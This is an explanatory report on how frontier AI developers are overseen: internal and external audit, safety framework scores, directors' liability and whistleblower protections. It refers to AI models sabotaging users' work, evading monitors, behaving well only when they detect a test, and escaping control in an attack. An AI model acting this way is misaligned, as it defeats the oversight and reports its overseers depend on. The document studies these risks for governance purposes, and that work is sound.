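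Suppose a developer's framework allows a release only if a monitor misses fewer than 5 percent of a model's attempts to sabotage its users' work. The team that built the model is responsible for the risk. It tests the monitor on 400 attempts, the monitor misses 16 (4 percent), and the team proposes a release.

Risk and compliance staff then challenge the proposal. They notice that people wrote all 400 attempts, and ask for 200 more written by a capable model. The monitor misses 24 of these (12 percent), so the team adds a second monitor, which cuts the misses to six (3 percent). The compliance officer records that the release now meets the framework, and the chief executive approves it.

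Internal auditors take no part in the approval. Three months later, they compare the approval papers for this release and nine others with the company's logs. They find that an engineer switched off the second monitor for 11 days in July to cut computing costs, and that something similar happened after two of the other releases. Nobody had told the compliance officer, who checked each release only on the day of approval. The auditors tell the board that the company approves models because of safeguards that it does not keep running.

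The auditors do not decide whether 3 percent is safe enough, because if they helped approve the release, they would be auditing their own decision.

In practice, companies do not always divide this work clearly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can challenge a release but not stop it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approves decisions and handles reports of breaches, and is poorly placed to challenge decisions they helped make.

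The model also has a mixed record in banking. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission concluded that the model had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibilities were blurred, and risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge revenue-earning staff. AI developers could easily repeat this mistake if they copied the structure without giving the staff in these oversight roles any power.

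### Schuett's case for internal audit

Outside directors work part-time and learn about risk mostly from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that internal audit would give an AI developer's board a second source of information. If the executive in charge of risk reports that a model is safe, the head of audit can tell the board if the method behind that conclusion is flawed.

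Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's own evaluations might mislead. Staff may not test for some capabilities, and laboratory results may not carry over to the real world. The people who interpret the results often built the model and want to release it. A model might also behave well only because it detects a test. Auditors could question how staff choose their tests, try to predict later results from earlier ones, and attend meetings where staff interpret the results. They could also check whether staff follow the safety framework in substance, since a pause would be so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate.

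He also suggests that internal auditors could receive concerns from staff, although this is not one of their typical tasks. An engineer who is afraid of a research lead could go to people who do not work for management, without taking dangerous information outside the company.

Schuett's example of a badly informed board is OpenAI's in November 2023. The directors dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them, and several lost their own seats when he returned. Schuett does not claim that auditors would have prevented this. They might have given the directors written findings to cite, which would have been easier to defend than a general loss of trust.

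One of three objections Schuett considers is that audits slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. He replies that a delay can also benefit the developer, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example shows that a rushed launch can be expensive, but not that an internal auditor would have caught the mistakes.

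Another objection is that executives find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Schuett accepts this and wants outside reviewers as well. He also acknowledges that the benefits depend on the individual auditors, and that few candidates understand both auditing and AI. He proposes training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing.

None of these objections seems strong enough to justify rejecting internal audit, but the evidence for its benefits is limited. Studies that Schuett cites associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other industries. But well-run companies may be more likely to invest in auditors, and accounting fraud is easier to recognise than an unfamiliar danger in a model.

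*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses how auditors should spend their time. Auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls, logs and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Examining the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce experts, interferes most with releases, and produces findings that go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay valid for longer.

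Major models come out about every 110 days, so an auditor who reports once a year would miss about three releases between reports. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules, and having a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The head of audit could see secrets that the company would not show to every contractor, which matters because wider access to technical information makes leaks more likely.

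If a developer can start with only one kind of audit, an audit of the systems around the model is probably the best choice. The Hugging Face attack began with a flaw in one of OpenAI's internal services, and an auditor did not need to understand the models' reasoning to ask who was monitoring that service.

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about how they manage systemic risk. They can choose who does this, and the Code does not require an internal audit department.

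### How the published frameworks scored

Few developers give internal auditors any role in their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion if it does not mention the practice and 100 percent if it commits the company to the highest standard.

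| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 0% |

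Even Microsoft's 50 percent is based on little more than a statement in its framework that the company's general governance procedures, including independent internal audit, apply to the framework. This could mean that auditors examine whether AI safeguards work, or only that they check whether staff completed the paperwork. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promises internal audits of compliance with its policy, but not of whether the policy controls the risk.

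A few companies scored better on other kinds of oversight. G42 received 90 percent for external audit, Anthropic 75 and OpenAI 50. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each received 90 percent for having a board committee that oversees risk, while nine of the twelve companies received 10 percent or less. Only Anthropic scored well for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, because of its Responsible Scaling Officer.

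A company that copied the best governance commitment on each criterion from its competitors would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because companies have not adopted practices, such as internal audit, that other industries developed long ago. Some of the technical criteria, by contrast, still lack mature methods, including measuring the risk from a frontier model.

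The scores measure published promises, not what companies do. Alphabet and Amazon have internal auditors, like other large listed companies, so a score near zero means only that the safety framework gives those auditors little or no role. A company could also promise thorough audits and then choose weak auditors. The assessment discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall, and this is a reason to give G42's rank a little less weight.

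### Changes since the assessment

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while the assessment was under way. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, xAI said only that it "may" give outside testers access to unredacted publications, which lowered its score.

Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which the company has since replaced. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to review regularly how it carries out the policy, to update the board every quarter on reports of possible breaches, including unsubstantiated ones, and to show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. These checks are useful, but the policy does not assign the internal review to a unit independent of management, so Anthropic's internal audit score would probably not rise much on the same criteria.

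In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Stelling and colleagues did not score it because they considered the scaling policy more comprehensive.

OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 is also newer than the assessment. OpenAI reassesses the framework at least once a year, and if it finds that it has failed to follow the European code, it must draw up a plan to correct the failure. The chief compliance officer can propose changes to the framework. In OpenAI's continuing legal and compliance reviews, the reviewers challenge the people who manage the risk. These reviews are not internal audits, because nobody outside that process tests the reviewers' work, and the framework's governance sections do not mention internal audit.

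Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, which, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require listed companies to have an internal audit function. But federal law will require Anthropic's managers to assess the company's controls over financial reporting, so the company will very likely need internal auditors for its accounts. Its board could then ask them to examine safety approvals too.

### Directors' and officers' duty of oversight

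Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, gives directors a personal reason to want such reports. The 1996 Caremark case concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The Delaware court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them.

The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in Stone v. Ritter (2006) that directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Both count as disloyalty to the company, so its charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages, although it can do so for carelessness.

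For years, almost no claims that directors had failed to oversee their company succeeded. Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) made such claims more viable. Listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream had killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received several warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell answered that it followed food safety regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court let the case proceed because food safety was essential to a company that sold only ice cream, and the board itself had to make an effort to monitor it.

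Boeing's shareholders won a similar ruling in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

The McDonald's decision of 2023 extended the duty of oversight to officers. A former head of human resources had allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and taken part in it. The court held that officers must watch for problems in their own area and report serious ones upwards. It added that a chief compliance officer is likely to have oversight responsibility across the whole company. At a frontier developer, that responsibility would include safety approvals, so a chief compliance officer who knowingly hid a pattern of skipped tests could be personally liable.

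The plaintiff must be a shareholder suing on the company's behalf, and must above all show bad faith. The company must have suffered a loss, and any damages go to it rather than to people the model hurt. Because the board normally decides whether the company sues, the plaintiff also needs specific facts showing that at least half of the directors could not judge the claim impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders usually look for these facts in board minutes, which they have a limited right to inspect.

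The table applies these rules to a hypothetical listed developer that has lost billions because of a dangerous model.

| What the board papers contain | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|
| No committee, schedule or rule for reporting on model safety | Good, if a court treats model safety like food safety at Blue Bell |
| Regular safety reports, one of which missed the danger | Weak, because a reporting system can fail without bad faith |
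| Repeated written warnings that models were escaping from tests, and no response | Good |
| A discussion of a 2 percent risk, followed by a lawful release | Very weak, because courts leave such decisions to directors |
| A decision to release although the directors knew that it would breach the framework | Good, if the breach is illegal |

Courts have not yet applied these cases to an AI safety approval. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, which is about self-improving AI systems, warns that judges have been slower to apply Marchand to software than to physical dangers. After hackers used SolarWinds' software to reach thousands of its customers, Delaware courts dismissed a claim against the company's directors because the complaint did not show bad faith. Courts have also refused to hold directors liable merely for failing to monitor an ordinary business risk.

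Stanford Law School advises general counsel to present AI safety to the board as a legal obligation rather than a business risk. The underlying law probably matters more than the label. Under SB 53, a large developer that promises to run a certain test is legally required to run it, and the board has to oversee compliance. Directors of Delaware companies may not knowingly let the company break the law because doing so is profitable, even if the penalty is small.

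OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, so it is hard to argue that the company had no reporting system. A shareholder would have to find out what the directors knew about the more than 80 losses of control, and when. If the minutes showed that the directors heard of escapes in May and asked no questions before the July attack, the claim would be serious. If nobody told them, the officers who kept quiet would be the more obvious defendants.

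Internal auditors would help directors by showing that a reporting system exists. But a written audit finding makes it much harder for a director to say later that nobody had warned the board. A board that cares more about avoiding liability than preventing accidents may therefore prefer not to request an audit.

### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

Criminal law can hold an individual reviewer liable more directly. Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, was Uber's chief security officer while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the company over a 2014 data breach. On 4 November 2016, he testified to the FTC about Uber's security. Ten days later, hackers told him about another breach, in which they had taken records on about 57 million users and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

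Sullivan did not tell the FTC. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. When Uber's new chief executive asked about the incident in 2017, Sullivan removed details about the stolen data from a summary his team had prepared. The company discovered the truth, told the public and dismissed him.

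In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious federal crime and actively concealing it. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. The judge warned that the next defendant in such a case should expect prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025. It rejected Sullivan's argument that the agreements had made the hackers' access lawful after the fact.

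Craig Clark, an in-house lawyer who advised Sullivan's security team, had worked on the breach response and the agreements with the hackers. Uber dismissed him too, but prosecutors gave him immunity and he testified against Sullivan. The defence argued that the legal department was responsible for deciding whether to disclose the breach and that Sullivan had relied on Clark. The jury convicted Sullivan. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, knew of the payment but faced no charges. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting what had happened and cooperating.

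The lesson for compliance officers is that a lawyer's involvement does not make concealment lawful, especially when the person asking for advice is also hiding the facts from everyone else. Sullivan did not tell the Uber lawyers who were dealing with the FTC about the new breach. Lawyers are not necessarily safer than security staff, since Clark received immunity in exchange for his testimony and being a lawyer did not protect Sullivan.

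The Sullivan case is relevant to AI developers only in some circumstances. The obstruction charge depended on an ongoing federal agency investigation. If a compliance officer hid a critical safety incident from California's Office of Emergency Services and no federal agency was investigating, that offence would not apply, and SB 53 would penalise only the company. Misprision requires a felony, and a model that breaks into a company on its own is not a person who can commit one. But if the FTC or the SEC were already asking a developer about its safety controls, an officer who hid a new escape would be in much the same position as Sullivan.

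### Reviewers with a protected position or a veto

Some laws give internal reviewers more protection than their employers would. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies that monitor people on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer. This probably includes any developer whose chatbot serves millions of Europeans. Such developers may therefore already employ a legally protected reviewer, but one responsible for privacy rather than catastrophic risk.

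A company may not tell its data protection officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports to the highest level of management and deals directly with the regulator. The officer may have other tasks if they don't create a conflict of interest. In 2020, the Belgian regulator fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran the compliance, risk and audit departments, and so had to check decisions made in those departments. A similar rule for AI safety would make it difficult for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both to approve decisions and to handle complaints about them.

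The data protection officer only advises and monitors. If the officer thinks that a new product breaks the law, the company can launch it anyway. European regulators recommend that the company record why it did not follow the advice.

Under EU medicines law, a drug company cannot sell a batch of medicine until a "qualified person" in the company has certified that staff made and tested it according to the law and the product's authorisation. The law sets the education and experience that the job requires, and the authorities can suspend a qualified person who neglects their duties.

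| | Data protection officer | Qualified person | Compliance officer at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the role | EU law | EU law | The company |
| Qualifications | Expert knowledge of data protection | A relevant degree and practical experience | None required by law |
| Power over a release | Advice | Veto | Whatever the company grants |
| Standard to apply | The GDPR | The law and a specification approved by a regulator | The law and a framework written by the company |

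The veto gives the qualified person a strong position even though the manufacturer pays their salary. A manager can replace a qualified person who refuses to sign, but the replacement would have to sign and would risk the same penalties. By contrast, a chief executive who dislikes a compliance officer's advice about a model can usually ignore it.

Giving someone this power over AI models would be harder. A qualified person compares a batch with a specification that a regulator has already approved, whereas an AI reviewer would often have to decide what counts as safe. Even in medicine, certification can miss a danger that the specification doesn't cover. In 2018, regulators began recalling batches of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, after finding that they contained a probable carcinogen called NDMA. Qualified persons had certified medicines that met their specifications, but the routine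 tests didn't cover NDMA because nobody had expected it.

A qualified person for AI could still certify narrower facts, for example that staff ran every required test on the exact version they plan to release, and that the safeguards described in the safety case are switched on. Checking these facts takes access and persistence more than a theory of acceptable risk. A developer could create such a role voluntarily, but unless the law prohibited releasing a model without the qualified person's signature, the chief executive could abolish the role the first time it delayed an important launch.

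## Protection for reviewers who report

A reviewer who cannot veto a release can still report it, but the company may dismiss them for doing so. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason. Whistleblower laws make an exception for protected disclosures. Each law defines these by who makes them, to whom, about what, and with what belief. If a report fails one of these conditions, that law does not protect the reviewer, even if the danger is real.

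California's SB 53 protects only covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Illinois General Assembly used the same definition. New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

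| | California, SB 53 | Illinois AI act | New York, Section 740 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Covered employees | Covered employees | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Workers, former workers, directors, shareholders, contractors and contractors' staff |
| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | The same, plus the state emergency agency | A supervisor or a public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | An internal channel or a public authority; sometimes the public |
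| About what | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The same danger, or a violation of the Illinois act | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a violation of any law | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law |
| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to think the information true |
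| Can the employee sue? | Yes | Not under the act itself | Yes | National law must provide a remedy |

Under the two AI acts, a reported danger does not have to be unlawful. An evaluator who estimates that a lawful release has a 1 percent chance of killing 1,000 people could send that estimate to California's attorney general. The general counsel who read the same estimate would probably have to keep it secret. The company could object that 1 percent is not a "substantial" danger, but the evaluator needs only reasonable cause to believe that it is. If the disaster would kill 20 people, the risk is not catastrophic under the law, and the evaluator would have to point to a violation, such as a breach of the safety framework.

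California's list of recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office accepts incident reports from the public. A covered employee who uses the office's form may have to rely on Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. That older law protects any employee who reports suspected illegality to a government agency or a superior, but not one who reports a danger that is legal.

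Both acts also require large developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. A report made through this channel need only be made in good faith. The company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. Anonymity may offer little protection in practice, though, because a report about a test that three people ran has only three possible authors.

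The acts differ most in what happens after a dismissal. In California, the employee must show that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The Illinois act creates no private right to sue and lists no penalty for retaliation. An employee there would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the AI act leaves intact. Since 2025 that law has also covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public, so the AI act adds little for a dismissed employee.

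### Four reviewers with the same evidence

Suppose four people learn that a large developer released a model without running a sabotage test that its framework requires, and each wants to tell the authorities. The table shows whether the laws above would protect each of them from dismissal.

| | California and Illinois AI acts | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house lawyer | Only if the job includes managing these risks, and secrecy rules still apply | Yes, but secrecy rules still apply | Yes, except for legally privileged information |
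| Compliance officer | Yes, if responsible for these risks | Yes | Yes |
| Outside auditor's employee | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Safety researcher | Yes, if the job is to assess or reduce these risks | Yes | Yes |

Among reviewers in the United States, employees of outside audit firms have the weakest protection. The AI acts restrict how a developer treats its own staff, and New York's law covers reports about the employee's own employer, which here is the audit firm, not the developer. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks it addressed. The lack of protection for auditors is strangest in Illinois, which requires outside audits but does not protect the people who carry them out. California's Section 1102.5 may stop an audit firm from punishing its own employee, but no law stops the developer from hiring a different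 firm the next year.

Researchers who train models and happen to notice a danger may also be left out if they are not "responsible" for assessing it. In California, they are protected if they report an illegally skipped test, but probably not if they report a lawful release that looks likely to kill people. California's and New York's general whistleblower laws protect compliance officers even when reporting is part of their job.

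The EU directive is the broadest of these laws and the only one that sometimes protects people who go to the press, for example when authorities fail to act in time or the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. However, it works through member states' national laws, so someone whose job and employer are in San Francisco would find it hard to use.

### In-house lawyers who sued

Lawyers face a particular difficulty because a law may protect them from dismissal for a disclosure that their duty of confidentiality prohibits. Even a lawyer who reported only to the board and was then dismissed may need confidential documents to prove the reason.

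The California Supreme Court dealt with both problems in *General Dynamics v. Superior Court* (1994). Andrew Rose, an in-house lawyer at the defence contractor General Dynamics for 14 years, said the company dismissed him partly because he had investigated drug use at a plant and warned that its pay policy might be illegal. The court held that in-house lawyers can sue if they are dismissed for following a mandatory ethical rule, or if a non-lawyer employee could sue over the same conduct and a rule or statute specifically permits the lawyer to reveal the information. Judges should use sealed records and similar measures to protect the client's secrets, but must dismiss the case if the lawyer cannot prove it without breaching privilege. The court allowed Rose's suit to continue on those terms.

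Under this ruling, a California lawyer has a good claim if a developer dismisses them for reporting a known violation of SB 53 to the board, because the professional rules required the report. A lawyer dismissed for sending the attorney general the 1 percent estimate probably does not have a good claim. SB 53 lists the attorney general as a recipient of reports, but it has no provision on lawyers' duty to keep client information secret, and courts are unlikely to treat that omission as permission to disclose the information.

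In 1985 Roger Balla, a lawyer for the medical supplier Gambro, objected to its plan to sell defective kidney dialysis equipment and told its president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale. Gambro dismissed him. In 1991 the Illinois Supreme Court held that he could not sue for retaliatory discharge, partly because the state's rules already required lawyers to reveal such dangers and they needed no further encouragement. An Illinois lawyer may therefore have to disclose a threat to life and then lose their job for doing so. It is unclear whether the state's Whistleblower Act now fills this gap.

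Federal law has given lawyers at listed companies more protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor or the government. Shawn and Lena Van Asdale were in-house lawyers at the slot machine maker International Game Technology. They suspected that Anchor Gaming had hidden a problem with a valuable patent before their employer bought it. They told the general counsel, who had previously held the same job at Anchor, and both lost their jobs in 2004. A trial judge dismissed their case, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2009 in *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology*. It held that confidentiality did not bar the suit and that the Van Asdales needed only a reasonable belief that fraud had occurred. In 2011 a jury awarded them about $2.2 million.

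Sanford Wadler was general counsel of Bio-Rad, a laboratory equipment company, for about 25 years. In 2013 he gave the board's audit committee a memo about possible bribery in China. Bio-Rad dismissed him four months later, saying his behaviour had become erratic. It relied on a critical performance review, but computer records showed that the review was created after his dismissal. The judge let Wadler use privileged material, and in 2017 a jury decided in his favour. He was awarded almost $11 million.

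In 2019 the Ninth Circuit reduced the jury's award in *Wadler v. Bio-Rad* to about $8 million. It set aside the Sarbanes-Oxley verdict over a faulty jury instruction but upheld the same damages under California law. The whole reduction came from losing the doubling of back pay under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that this act protects only people who report to the SEC, and Wadler had reported only inside the company. Lawyers are especially likely to miss out on the act's protection because their professional rules direct them to report to the board first.

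These federal protections now matter for Anthropic's lawyers but not yet for OpenAI's, because OpenAI is unlisted. They could also help an outside auditor's employees, since the US Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. But all of these protections require a suspected fraud or similar offence, and a dangerous model involves neither if the company describes it honestly.

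### Awards from the SEC

The SEC also pays whistleblowers whose original information leads to sanctions above $1 million. They can receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. A safety researcher who showed that a developer had lied to investors about its safeguards could qualify. Most of the professionals who review approvals face extra limits.

Lawyers generally cannot receive an SEC whistleblower award for information they learned through privileged communications or by representing the client, unless the SEC's rules or state professional rules allowed them to disclose it. California lawyers will seldom qualify for this exception.

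Compliance officers, internal auditors and people at firms hired for such work are normally ineligible for SEC rewards as well. The SEC worried that they would hold problems back to report for a reward instead of fixing them. They can still qualify if they reasonably believe that disclosure is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also qualify by reporting internally and waiting 120 days. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties whose company had not acted within the 120 days, and in 2015 it paid a compliance officer between $1.4 million and $1.6 million. Accountants who discover a violation while auditing a company's financial statements face stricter limits.

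The 120-day wait suits accounting fraud better than AI. It is longer than the usual gap between major models, so a compliance officer who waited would often be reporting on a model the company had already replaced. The programme also does not pay for information merely because it reveals a danger. New York City's council is considering a law that would give whistleblowers a share of fines on AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*.

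### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company accused them of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", allegedly by sharing it with an outside AI safety organisation. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

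Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. Both accounts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

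On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety bodies. They wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

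OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

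It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. If Korbak's job was to talk to METR, doing so is a weak reason to dismiss him, unless he shared something he had no authority to share. OpenAI may have proof that he did and a legitimate reason to keep it private. But when a company gives no written reason, others cannot check its explanation, including the colleagues who now have to decide what they may tell an outside assessor.

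Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, points out that California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. On that view, whatever the three told METR was unprotected. Korbak's internal warnings may have been protected, because all three probably counted as covered employees and a warning to a superior can be a protected disclosure. Korbak would still have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A memo naming a model and the harm it could do would make a much stronger case than a general worry about monitoring, which might be too vague.

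If Korbak showed that his warnings contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. Its main evidence would presumably be the internal investigation. If lawyers ran it, OpenAI might have to give up privilege over the findings to rely on them.

None of the three appears to have sued. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Congressman Greg Casar said the dismissals looked like "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation from the company.

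The dispute resembles an earlier one. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the reason was her sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The rules on burden of proof are so important because in both disputes the company gave a reason unrelated to safety.

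### The former Anthropic researcher's testimony

Jacob Coxon, whom some news outlets call the Anthropic whistleblower, resigned from the company in September 2026. On 5 October he told the New York City Council that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI", possibly ending in human extinction, and that the companies were "extremely reckless" (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). At the same hearing, a council member asked Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, about the dismissals. Dwyer had not been involved in the decision but said that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation.

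Coxon's testimony is evidence of what a former insider believes about the whole industry. The published accounts do not describe a particular unsafe approval or breach of Anthropic's policy that a regulator could investigate, and they do not mention any retaliation by Anthropic.

If Coxon had still worked at Anthropic, the law might not have protected his testimony. SB 53 does not cover reports to a city council. California's general whistleblower law protects testimony to a public body, but only about suspected violations of law. Section 740 would have been more useful to an employee in New York, because it covers reports to elected local bodies and dangers that break no law. Anthropic could still have argued that a forecast about all AI companies did not describe a "specific" danger.

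### The federal bill

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount.

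The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would address much of this complaint. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be catastrophic. They could report to a superior, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress, and would need only a reasonable belief that what they reported was true. A successful claimant would get their job back with double back pay, and the company could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

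The bill would clearly benefit compliance officers and safety researchers. It would also protect an outside auditor's employees from the audit firm, which counts as their employer under the bill, although the developer could still stop using the firm. Lawyers would gain less, because the bill protects only a "lawful act", and a disclosure that breaches the duty of confidentiality may not qualify. Disclosures to METR or a newspaper would remain unprotected.

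Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. Twenty-two groups wrote in support to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but this need not hurt the bill's chances, since three of its six original sponsors are Democrats.

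## External auditors

A company hires external auditors, sometimes because the law requires it, to examine its conduct and give outsiders a conclusion they can rely on. This differs from whistleblowing, which tells outsiders about a problem the company would rather keep quiet. An audit needs criteria to measure the company against, evidence of what it did, a stated conclusion, and a reader other than the client.

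Suppose a developer's framework requires ten tests before every release. The auditor uses the list of tests as the criteria and the test logs as the evidence, and might conclude that the developer ran all ten tests before each of its four releases in 2028. A customer or regulator who reads this conclusion no longer has to rely on the developer's own claim.

If a developer asks an outsider only to "look at our safety", the outsider has no criteria to apply, and two honest examiners could reach opposite results. If only the developer's managers read the result, the work is consulting, however good it is. Much outside testing of AI models is like this. Experts a developer hires to attack a model before release usually look for any flaw they can find and report it to the developer.

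### The auditor's duty to the public

The US Supreme Court distinguished auditors from lawyers in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). The tax authority was investigating the oil company Amerada Hess and demanded papers from its auditor, Arthur Young, including estimates of how much extra tax the company might owe. An appeals court had protected the papers much as courts protect a lawyer's work product, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that protection. It reasoned that a lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate, whereas an auditor who certifies public accounts has a "public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client".

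A lawyer who discovers that a developer skipped a required test advises the company in private and usually has to keep the matter confidential, even if the company ignores the advice. An auditor whose report covers that test cannot give a clean conclusion, even though the company is paying for the audit. Auditors also keep clients' information confidential, so the public normally sees their conclusion without the underlying evidence.

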